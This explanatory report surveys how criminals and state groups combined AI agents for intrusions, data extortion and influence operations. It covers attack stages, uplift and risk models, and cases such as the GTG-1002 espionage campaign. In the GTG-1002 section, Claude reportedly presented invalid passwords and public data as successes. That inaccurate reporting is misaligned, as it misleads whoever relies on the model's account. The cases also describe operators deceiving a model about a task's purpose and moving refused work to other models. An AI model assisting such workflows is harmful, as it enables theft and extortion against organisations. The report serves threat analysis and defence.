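# Malicious AI workflows: how AI models are combined for cyberattacks, data theft and disinformation, and what the evidence shows

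## What a malicious AI workflow is

A malicious AI workflow is a series of tasks in a cyberattack or influence campaign, where AI models do several of the tasks and pass on their results. A person sets up the workflow and intends the harm. The models are mostly the same ones people use for office work and programming: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

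A malicious AI workflow is a misuse of AI in which the output of one step feeds the next. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from Bangladesh in which a program requested batches of invented headlines and news stories from Claude, other software turned them into video, and a script queued the videos for YouTube. A scammer who asks a chatbot to translate one message has also misused a model, but has not built a workflow.

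Much of a malicious AI workflow may predate its use of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) noted that the people the company had banned were mostly adding AI to existing workflows rather than designing new ones around it. Some later operators did design workflows around AI, but the stages of the work have hardly changed.

### The stages of an intrusion

An attack chain is the series of stages in an intrusion, from choosing a target, through gaining access, to taking data or causing damage. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, divides the chain much more finely than the table below. The table's right-hand column lists tasks that Anthropic or MITRE has recorded models doing in real operations.

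| Stage | The work | What a model can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Choosing targets and learning what systems and staff they have | Searching public sources, identifying exposed systems, compiling target lists |
| Preparation | Obtaining or writing tools, and setting up servers and fake websites | Writing and debugging code, setting up the infrastructure |
| Initial access | Getting in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceptive message (phishing) | Writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), running the phishing campaign |
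| Lateral movement | Going from one compromised machine to others in the same network | Mapping the network, finding further passwords, running commands |
| Keeping access | Staying in after the victim changes passwords or updates defences | Checking whether security products have noticed the intruder's tools, and revising the tools |
| Collection and exfiltration | Finding valuable data and copying it out | Querying databases, sorting and summarising what they hold |
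| Use | Extortion, sale or intelligence work | Organising stolen records so that people can search them |

Few intrusions are difficult at every stage. An attacker who starts with a working password does not need an exploit, and Anthropic found that most of the break-ins by one group of data thieves began with compromised credentials. Anthropic argues that AI poses a larger risk in the other stages of an attack than in finding zero-days, the flaws unknown to a software's vendor that public discussion tends to focus on. In those other stages, models let attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer people. Anthropic bases this judgement on cases it chose to publish, which it says are the most notable ones and not typical misuse.

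### The stages of an influence operation

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public discussion by deception, usually hiding who is behind it. Unlike intrusions, influence operations have no agreed chain of stages, but the cases that providers (the companies that develop models and offer access to them) have published involve much the same tasks.

| Stage | The work | What a model can contribute |
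|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing audiences, themes and people to attack | Drafting campaign plans and profiles of audiences |
| Personas and outlets | Inventing commentators, reporters and news sites | Writing biographies, making profile pictures, building websites |
| Content | Writing, translating and illustrating posts and articles | Producing large batches in many languages |
| Posting and amplification | Publishing the content and making it look popular | Writing comments in bulk and the software that manages accounts |
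| Account upkeep | Keeping fake accounts alive on platforms that remove them | Drafting operating guidelines, handling lists of accounts |
| Reporting | Showing a client or superior what the team has done | Editing status reports, building dashboards |

Some of the best evidence comes from the last row, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) draws on work reports that the operators had asked ChatGPT to write and polish. In other cases, Anthropic found operators using Claude to write doctrine manuals, employment contracts that demanded political loyalty, and scoring schemes for ranking their own staff.

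AI providers and social media platforms see different stages of this process. A provider may catch an operation while its operators are still planning and writing, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens after the content is published. A platform usually notices the operation only once the content is circulating. Neither can easily reconstruct the whole operation from its own records.

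### Agents, scaffolds and orchestration

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it cannot scan a network or open a file. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for choosing the next action. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or something else stops it.

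The scaffold is the code, tools, stored notes and standing instructions around a model that make long tasks possible. Attackers do not have to write their own. PentAGI, for example, is a publicly available framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Anthropic found several operators using such frameworks or derivatives of them. In a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage and labels GTG-20006 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"), the human operator stepped in mainly to edit the scaffold's written instructions, which drove the workflows.

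Memory is the part of the scaffold that carries information from one working session to the next. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, saved its target lists, stolen credentials, progress and standing instructions so that an agent could resume in the middle of a campaign. Influence operators saved files of political doctrine and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Because the files set out the line to follow, the people producing content did not need to coordinate or even know one another.

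Orchestration means dividing a goal into tasks, assigning them to models or agents, and combining the results. A person, an ordinary script or another model can do this. GTG-10007 used a lead agent, which divided reconnaissance and the work inside compromised networks among many subagents running in parallel.

### Four arrangements

Public reports describe four ways of fitting models into an operation. They are not exclusive, and some operators have used more than one.

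The arrangement that has drawn the most attention uses many agents that all run on the same model. GTG-10007's subagents are one example. Another is GTG-1002, a September 2025 campaign in which, according to MITRE ATT&CK, agents running on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code targeted about 30 organisations. This arrangement lets one operator pursue several victims, or several parts of one network, at the same time, but a single provider handles all the requests and may be able to reconstruct most of the operation.

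Other operators use models from several providers for different tasks, sometimes because one model lacks a capability. Claude does not generate images, so the Bangladeshi operator had it write image descriptions, which Anthropic thinks probably went to another company's model. In other cases, a model has refused part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user also wrote that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this. In intrusion work, the exploit_agent framework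 combined several leading commercial models with locally run ones, according to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026).

When an operation uses models from several providers, each provider sees only part of it. OpenAI learned that an influence operation it removed in 2024 had the same operator as one Anthropic exposed in 2025, and it could learn this only because Anthropic had published its findings.

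A third possibility is to have the malware itself consult a model while it runs. A program already on the victim's machine obtains new code or instructions from the model and acts on them, whereas in the cases above the model works on the attacker's side and sends out finished messages, commands or programs. In November 2025 Google reported that attackers had begun using such malware in live operations, with tools that alter their behaviour during execution. Google also described malware that generates scripts and changes its own code as it runs. GTG-20006 falls outside this category because its agents rewrote detected malware on the attackers' side, before the tools went out again.

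Finally, a model can do some of the work in a newsroom or troll operation that people already run and edit. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users worked this way for Russian state media outlets. The outlets already had editors, broadcast slots and audiences, and Claude let each staff member produce more. OpenAI linked a more loosely organized content farm, which it named "Fish Food", to the Russian social media network Rybar. The farm's main user had ChatGPT write batches of short comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not establish how the comments got from the user to those accounts.

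### How much the AI does

Autonomy is how much of an operation the AI carries out without a human decision. It varies continuously, but three levels are enough to describe it for most purposes.

A model acting as an adviser answers questions, drafts text or writes code, and a person decides what to do with the result. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes malware developers who used ChatGPT this way. They collected pieces of code from it and probably assembled them elsewhere. Many of their requests could have come from an ordinary programmer, which makes this kind of use hard to detect.

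When a model works as an operator under direction, a person picks each target and the model itself runs commands on the victim's systems, gathers passwords and copies data. Anthropic places much of GTG-20006's activity in this category.

In a largely unattended operation, agents work for hours or days with little supervision, often against several victims at once. Anthropic puts parts of three criminal and hacktivist campaigns in this class, along with GTG-20006's scheduled jobs for renewing stolen access and copying data from victims' cloud storage. GTG-20006 therefore appears at two levels of autonomy, so it makes more sense to rate each task than the group as a whole.

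The word "largely" matters in that label. In September 2026 Anthropic described operations that ran autonomously with minimal human input. According to Riley, Google said in the same month that it had not yet observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. Both statements can be true, because minimal input is still some input and each company sees different attackers. Comparing claims about "autonomous" attacks therefore requires checking which standard each one uses.

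Greater autonomy also does not mean greater harm, and Anthropic treats autonomy and severity separately. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, while its severity depends on many other things, including who the victim is and what the attacker takes. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit, and in several of the most serious compromises a person directed every step. By contrast, GTG-10007 ran thirteen unsupervised agents on a schedule to collect material that was already public.

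Even when an operation runs unattended, a person has directed it at a victim. This report therefore excludes cases in which an agent attacked systems without a malicious operator.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with an AI model than the same actor would have achieved with other available means, such as search engines, ready-made tools, hired help or a weaker model. A mediocre model may give a novice much more uplift than a model that writes excellent code gives a skilled team, if it only saves the team an afternoon.

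AI providers use different criteria to assess malicious workflows. Anthropic asks how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of the operation. In its October 2025 cases, OpenAI asked whether the model had given attackers capabilities they could not have found in public sources, and saw no evidence that it had. It judged that one phishing group mainly wanted small gains in efficiency.

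These findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic also reports that none of the 2026 intrusions it documented depended on a technique wholly new to defenders, but it claims that one person with AI agents could do what used to take a team. AI can therefore help attackers do much more without giving them new techniques, and the increase in volume may matter more to victims who were previously not worth an attacker's time.

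No provider can watch the same attacker carry out the same job without AI. Even with the best records, uplift estimates from real cases are therefore judgements about what the attacker would have achieved without it.

### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

- February 2024: OpenAI begins its public reporting on malicious use of its models.
- January 2025: Google publishes an analysis titled *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*.
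- March 2025: Anthropic publishes a threat report on misuse of Claude. Further reports follow in August and November.
- September 2025: The GTG-1002 campaign takes place. Anthropic documents it in November.
- October 2025: OpenAI puts the number of networks it has disrupted and reported since February 2024 at more than 40.
- November 2025: Google reports AI-enabled malware in live operations.
- 12 February 2026: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes productivity gains for attackers in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development.
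- 25 February 2026: OpenAI publishes its account of what a Chinese user called "cyber special operations".
- 11 May 2026: Google (2026) reports the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI.
- June 2026: OpenAI reports two China-linked influence operations on American technology policy.
- 8 September 2026: Google discloses that attackers compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours with a multi-agent framework, a case covered in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).
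- September 2026: Anthropic publishes cases from December 2025 to August 2026.
- 30 October 2026: Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives defenders guidance on intrusions that use agentic penetration-testing frameworks.
- 16 November 2026: Google reports exploit_agent, the first framework it has seen attackers use to turn security patches into exploits with no human in the loop.

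## What theory predicts about combining models and about uplift

On paper, uplift is the difference between two amounts of expected harm, meaning the harm that attackers would do on average in, say, a year:

*uplift = expected harm with the model − expected harm with the best alternative*

Most disagreements about uplift start with the baseline, which is what the attacker could do without the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) uses the term "marginal risk" for what a model adds beyond the risks already possible without it, and notes that people often struggle to agree on the baseline. The baseline also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang therefore wants evaluators to state six things about the attacker before they test a model: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise one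 evaluator can assume a state agency and another a lone novice, and they will report very different uplift for the same model without either having made a mistake.

Many studies report uplift as a ratio instead of a difference, which can make a smaller increase in harm look larger. If a model raises the yearly harm from one kind of fraud from $1 million to $3 million, the harm triples and victims lose $2 million more. If it raises the harm from another kind from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, the harm grows by only 20%, but victims lose $200 million more.

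### Attempts, success and damage

Expected harm is roughly a product:

*expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success*

Speed mainly raises the number of attempts, because an attacker who finishes a job in a day can start the next one sooner. It may also raise the chance of success if defenders need longer than a day to react. Scale, or working on many victims at once, also raises the number of attempts, but it could lower the average damage, since attackers who can make more attempts may move on to poorer victims. Skill can change all three terms. It lets people attack who previously could not, makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and lets attackers reach better-defended victims with more to lose.

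Because the terms multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in harm. For example, twice as many attempts, a 50% higher chance of success and 20% more damage per success would result in 3.6 times the harm.

Researchers classify these effects differently. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) calls better skills "capability uplift" and greater speed and scale "throughput uplift". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses "uplift" only for AI that helps a person, and "autonomy" for AI that carries out the attack itself. In the formula above, autonomy is another source of uplift, because the number of attempts is less limited by a person's working hours.

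### When every stage must succeed

Suppose an attack has ten stages, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each one 90 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. At 99 per cent per stage, the chance is about 90 per cent.

| Reliability at each stage | Chance that all ten succeed | The same, with one retry at each stage |
|---|---|---|
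| 50% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

A model that scores high on separate stages can therefore look closer to completing an attack than it is. As those scores rise further, a small gain can produce a large jump in completed attacks. Readers of a test on a practice network need to know whether the agent finished the whole attack, as well as how many steps it completed.

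The calculation assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that passing one does not change the odds of passing the next, but real stages rarely are. A badly maintained network is probably weak at every stage, so an attacker who gets through the first has probably found an easy victim. With 90 per cent reliability at each stage, the overall chance of success could in principle be as high as 90 per cent, if the same tenth of victims accounted for every failure, or as low as zero, if each stage stopped a different tenth. The exact overall chance is the product of each stage's chance of success given success in the stages before it, whether or not the stages are independent. Evaluators who test each stage separately do not measure those conditional chances.

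If each stage succeeds 90 per cent of the time, allowing a second independent try cuts its failure rate to 1 per cent and raises the chance that every stage succeeds from 35 per cent to 90. But a second try helps only if the first failure was bad luck. A model that lacks a skill will probably fail the same way again, and a failed try may alert the defenders. In tests that Liu and colleagues reported in early 2026, agents typically either succeeded on the first try or failed to recover from their errors.

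Human help has a similar effect. If a person can fix half of the failures at each stage, reliability rises from 90 to 95 per cent per stage and the overall chance of success rises from 35 to 60 per cent. This takes the person's time, which limits the number of attempts. A low chance of success can still lead to a lot of harm when each attempt takes little money or effort. At a 1 per cent success rate, a thousand attempts produce ten victims on average.

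The arithmetic is the same whether one model or several do the work. Evidence that each model is safe by itself does not guarantee that a combination of them is safe.

### The stage that limits attackers

If one stage of an attack is much harder than the rest, improving the other stages barely raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose nine stages each succeed 99 per cent of the time and the tenth succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The whole attack then succeeds about 18 per cent of the time. Making the nine easy stages perfect would raise that to 20 per cent, while raising the hard stage to 60 per cent would raise it to about 55 per cent.

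Rodriguez and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to costs. They argue that the main danger from advanced AI in cybersecurity is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare expertise, because those stages have limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. To find these bottlenecks, they chose thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take for a Google colleague of median skill to repeat them without AI. The experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses for each stage, and any stage that needed at least 10 per cent of the total counted as a bottleneck.

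Preparing the tools was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36 per cent of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19 per cent. Exploitation, which gets much of the attention in AI testing, was a bottleneck in only four and took about 10 per cent.

These shares limit how much AI can save. If AI made preparation free, an average attack on the list would cost 36 per cent less, and a fixed budget would pay for about 56 per cent more attacks. Making the cheapest phase free would save only 3 per cent. Without the cost of preparation, reconnaissance would become the bottleneck, at 30 per cent of the remaining cost, so researchers have to redo the analysis as models improve.

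The 10 per cent threshold for a bottleneck is rather low. If the experts' seven phases cost the same, each would account for 14 per cent of the total, so a phase can count as a bottleneck while costing less than average. The choice of attacks matters more, because they are famous cases, several carried out by states, and the experts estimated the costs for a skilled professional. A petty criminal may get stuck at a stage that this professional would finish quickly.

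### A risk model of ransomware

A quantitative risk model puts numbers into the formula. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the organisation SaferAI, built nine such models, ranging from fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Their fullest example is ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. In this version they also steal data and threaten to publish it. The attackers are groups of about ten people, and the victims are firms with 75 to 250 employees. The researchers first estimated the harm without AI:

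| Input | Best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of technical success | 6.4% | Nine uncertain steps, with best guesses from 50% to 90% each |
| Average ransom, counting victims who pay nothing | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

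Multiplying the best guesses gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year. An attacker has only a 6.4 per cent chance of completing the whole chain, even though each step has at least a 50 per cent chance of success.

Few of these inputs come directly from public data. The researchers arrived at ten groups by starting from an assumed 700 criminal partners of ransomware services and narrowing that number in four rough steps, based on group size, type of victim and methods. They had three estimates of attempts per year, 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200.

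They then asked how AI would change the inputs. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited estimated each input, assuming that attackers had an AI able to solve particular problems from two public test sets, Cybench and BountyBench. The experts gave their estimates twice, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. A narrower earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), drew on eleven experts and concluded that the models of that time might raise a cybercrime group's likelihood of success with malware by 5 to 10 per cent.

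Human experts worked on only one of the nine models, the ransomware case. For the others, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware case as a check. The simulated probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The human estimates also implied a much larger increase in total harm, in places more than ten times as large.

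With AI as capable as the best of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine risk models. It fell in the other two, which cover espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts expecting AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly to these experts giving narrower ranges, which lowered the averages. The second cause is a flaw in the method, so the decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

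No single term accounted for most of the increase across the models, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. This doesn't fit well with what Rodriguez and colleagues judged in early 2025, that AI mainly added speed and scale. But the simulated experts gave low estimates for quantities in the one case where a comparison was possible, so they may have underestimated attempts per attacker in other cases too.

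For ransomware against small firms with October 2025 AI, the simulated experts' estimates give a 90 per cent range of $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. The most likely value is $103 million. This is not comparable with the $102 million figure for ransomware without AI, because that figure comes from multiplying single best guesses, while the $103 million comes from 100,000 random draws from lopsided ranges.

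The model also assumes that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI, that safeguards do not stop them, and that defenders do not improve in response. These assumptions all raise the estimate. But AI has advanced a great deal since October 2025, so the researchers' second setting, in which AI can solve everything in both test sets, is probably a better guide to the AI of late 2026. In that setting, the most likely figure roughly doubles to $196 million. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The model is more useful for identifying which guess two people disagree about.

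### Swarms and scarce attention

The formula suits influence operations less well. The attempts are posts, comments and fake personas, and an attempt succeeds when somebody notices and believes it. The damage is a change in opinion or behaviour, which has no agreed unit of measurement. AI clearly makes attempts cheaper, but there is dispute over whether the other terms fall as the number of attempts grows.

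*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of swarms of malicious AI agents that work together, imitate human social behaviour and adapt as they go. It points out that generative tools can already expand propaganda output without making it less credible, and can cheaply produce falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than those written by humans. Coordination could add to the effect of volume, because personas that answer and agree with one another might make a fringe opinion look common, while unconnected posts are easy to ignore. The paper presents this as a danger whose ultimate impact is "not predetermined".

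*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about generative AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation are overblown. More content would have little effect because people already have far more to read than they can take in. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, adds that better quality may conflict with a producer's wish to seem authentic. It also says that personalised messages persuade few people because most recipients don't pay attention to them, and that generative AI does little to improve the systems that deliver messages to chosen users. Simon and Altay's *Generative AI and elections* takes the same view of AI's effect on voting.

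The reply that attention is scarce is strong because people do not pick posts at random. They tend to follow sources they know, and platforms rank what they see, so most extra posts from unknown accounts go unread. Scarcity alone does not settle the matter, because if people did pick at random, an operation that went from one post in a thousand to ten in a thousand would get ten times the attention, however scarce attention was.

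This argument answers concerns about easily produced content well, but it answers concerns about swarms less well, because agents that build relationships and imitate popularity might win attention that bulk posting cannot. The measured audiences of real operations are more direct evidence of whether such agents would succeed than either argument is.

### What the formulas cannot supply

Estimating an attack's chance of success requires the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, and most attempts are missing from the data. Attackers publish little about their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

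Multiplying a baseline doesn't work for new kinds of attack, because the baseline is zero if nobody attempts them today. Researchers then have to guess how many attackers would appear, which is harder than guessing how much an existing number would grow. Averages also hide rare disasters, because the same expected harm could come from thousands of small thefts or from a single catastrophe every few decades. A government would want to know which it faced.

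Experiments that compare people working with and without AI can fill some of these gaps, mainly by estimating the chance of success at tasks that volunteers can safely attempt. They cannot show how many criminals will take up a tool, or how a state's spies would use it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in any of the terms, so for now linking them depends on expert judgement. A provider that sets a test score as the threshold for stronger safeguards also relies on that judgement.

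## Intrusions and data theft seen in AI providers' own records

AI providers have records of both failed and successful attacks, so they can supply some of the numbers that risk estimates lack. For example, Anthropic tracked one hacktivist's attempts on 42 targets in 2026 and found that at least 14 were breached. But providers decide which cases to publish, and outsiders can check little of what they report.

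### What a provider can see

A provider has every request that people send to the models it hosts and every answer the models return. When a model works as an agent, the provider also has its tool calls (the instructions it gives to other software) and their results. If an agent runs a command on a victim's server, the provider receives the server's reply too, so it can see part of the victim's network from the attacker's side.

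In its report on GTG-1002, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic noted that the attackers fed Claude much more data than it wrote in reply. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material, since a model that mainly explains things to a person would write more.

Account details and working hours help to identify attackers. OpenAI found a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the GTG-1002 operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. These clues prove little by themselves, but Klein also pointed to servers and behaviour that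 overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and said he could not disclose all the evidence.

Providers usually can't track code once a user copies it elsewhere. OpenAI could not confirm what the malware developers it banned in 2025 did with their code. Providers also can't see what attackers do with other models. When attackers use stolen access keys, as several did in 2026, their requests appear under the key owner's name.

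The records can also be misleading because they include the model's own account of what it achieved. During GTG-1002, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Attackers can exaggerate too. In a 2026 case, criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could remotely control the chargers in customers' homes, and Anthropic reports this only as their claim. To confirm that an intrusion succeeded, a provider often needs evidence from the victim or another company.

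### Data extortion by one operator

In the first of Anthropic's major intrusion cases, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) calls the operation GTG-2002. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

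Claude carried out tasks at nearly every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for ways in, found the important servers inside victims' networks, collected passwords and wrote malware. It then extracted and sorted the stolen records, which included bank details, patient information and defence documents under export control.

The criminal threatened to publish the victims' data but did not encrypt their files, which ransomware groups usually do. Claude analyzed the stolen financial records to suggest how much each victim might pay, and wrote ransom notes to match. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

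Tests of hacking skill would not cover this last part of the work, because reading an organisation's accounts and drafting a threatening letter take no technical ability. But this criminal hoped to make money from the access this way, and language models do both tasks well.

Anthropic's description of the human role in the operation changed within three months. In August it wrote that Claude made tactical and strategic decisions. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes an interview in which Klein said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November Anthropic contrasted the same operation with GTG-1002 and said that people had still been very much involved in directing the earlier one. These descriptions could both be accurate if the criminal set the goals and Claude decided how to reach them. Still, how autonomous an attack sounds depends partly on which other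 attack it is compared with.

Anthropic published simulated versions of the case's ransom note, instruction file and attack summary. This protects the victims and keeps working methods out of circulation, but readers have not seen any of the original records.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It spent ten days investigating the campaign's extent and banned accounts as it found them. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. It also found signs that the attackers had passed their access on to other teams for longer-term spying.

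A person began each attack by entering a target. The group's software then divided the work into small technical tasks and assigned them to several instances of Claude, which mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. The operators lied to Claude about the purpose of the tasks. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, so the group's contribution was mainly the software that connected them to Claude.

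People kept control at certain points. They approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords for lateral movement, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic gives two examples of how long this took:

| Task | Claude's time | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and exploiting it | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

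On these figures, people did at most about 14 per cent of the work, measured by time. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently across the whole campaign.

Claude's false findings hindered the attackers, because somebody had to check every result. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operators probably also had to know enough about hacking to recognise a false result.

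### The dispute over GTG-1002

The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent drew criticism almost at once. Anthropic had inferred it from the number and speed of requests and from patterns of activity, but published no calculation. At times Claude handled several operations per second, which is faster than a person could type, but an ordinary script could have matched it. The speed shows that software was sending the requests, but finding out how much Claude was deciding would require reading their content.

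In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa said the campaign looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy, and that existing frameworks and scripts could have been about as efficient. Seun Ajao, who lectures in data science and AI, found many of the details plausible but thought the autonomy was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks themselves trivial but thought it was newsworthy that an AI had largely orchestrated them.

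Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Anthropic's percentage covers tactical work but not building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and took a lot of human labour. He also said that after Claude found a target's systems, a person had to review the results before it tested them. CyberScoop counted at least four such checks in Anthropic's diagram of the attack.

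Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. If one operator did the work of ten, Claude replaced about 90 per cent of the labour, which matches Anthropic's estimate. But both figures are judgements by the same company, so the second does little to confirm the first. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked which tasks AI had speeded up beyond what standard tools could do, how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were.

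Critics also objected to the lack of technical evidence. Security companies normally publish indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses that let other organisations recognise the same attacker, but Anthropic published none in its report on GTG-1002. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without indicators, organisations could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist who writes as djnn complained that outsiders could verify little of the account.

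Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and had chosen not to publish them. This answers the complaint only for defenders in those groups. Publishing the indicators could have helped outsiders confirm that the attacks took place. It would not have settled the argument about autonomy, because no one can tell from a server address whether a person or a model chose the commands. Only the session records, which Anthropic holds, could show that.

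Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* mentions researchers who suspected a marketing tactic to exaggerate AI's apparent abilities. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have an interest in seeming to make powerful models and in some kinds of regulation, but LeCun had an interest too, since Meta was releasing open-weight models. The report was also embarrassing for Anthropic, because it disclosed that spies had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It included Claude's false findings and the low number of successes, which a pure advertisement would have left out. The conflict of interest is a good reason to want independent checks,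 but it is weak evidence that the account is false.

Another objection was that Chinese state hackers had little reason to use an American model whose provider could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found this so odd that she wondered whether they wanted to be caught, as a message to Washington. That seems less likely now, because Chinese-speaking espionage operators used Claude again in 2026 and OpenAI found Chinese influence operators using ChatGPT that year. OpenAI could not determine why the influence operators had chosen an American model, but they may have preferred it to the alternatives.

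Anthropic disclosed more in its September 2026 report. It published indicators for several groups, gave some operators' online names, and linked one group to earlier public reporting. It also noted that Microsoft had described one of that group's methods in July. These details meet much of the demand for evidence that defenders can use. Readers still have only Anthropic's account of how much the AI did. For example, Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work in one large theft, but gives no measurement to support this.

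### OpenAI's cases of 2025

OpenAI's intrusion cases from the same year look much less dramatic. *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025), which OpenAI published in June, describes Russian-speaking developers who used ChatGPT to improve Windows malware, fix errors in their code and set up the servers that would control infected machines. In October OpenAI published three more cases, involving operators who worked in Russian, Korean and Chinese.

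The Russian-speaking operator in the October report seems to have been fairly capable. Many of the requests required detailed knowledge of Windows, while others were for routine work such as generating passwords in bulk. The operator returned to the same code across conversations, which suggested ongoing development rather than casual testing. ChatGPT did not run any of the tools for the operator.

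Each Korean-language account seems to have had a particular job. One user might work on a browser extension while another configured a private network. Their activity resembled a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described. It was also consistent with what is publicly known about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the activity to them. OpenAI also found no evidence that ChatGPT had written the malware in Trellix's report.

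The Chinese-language group wrote phishing emails and developed malware. Its targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. OpenAI judged the group's members technically competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed the details of encryption but then used a simple fixed key, and they left implausible contact details in otherwise polished emails. ChatGPT helped mainly with language, small coding tasks and quick fixes.

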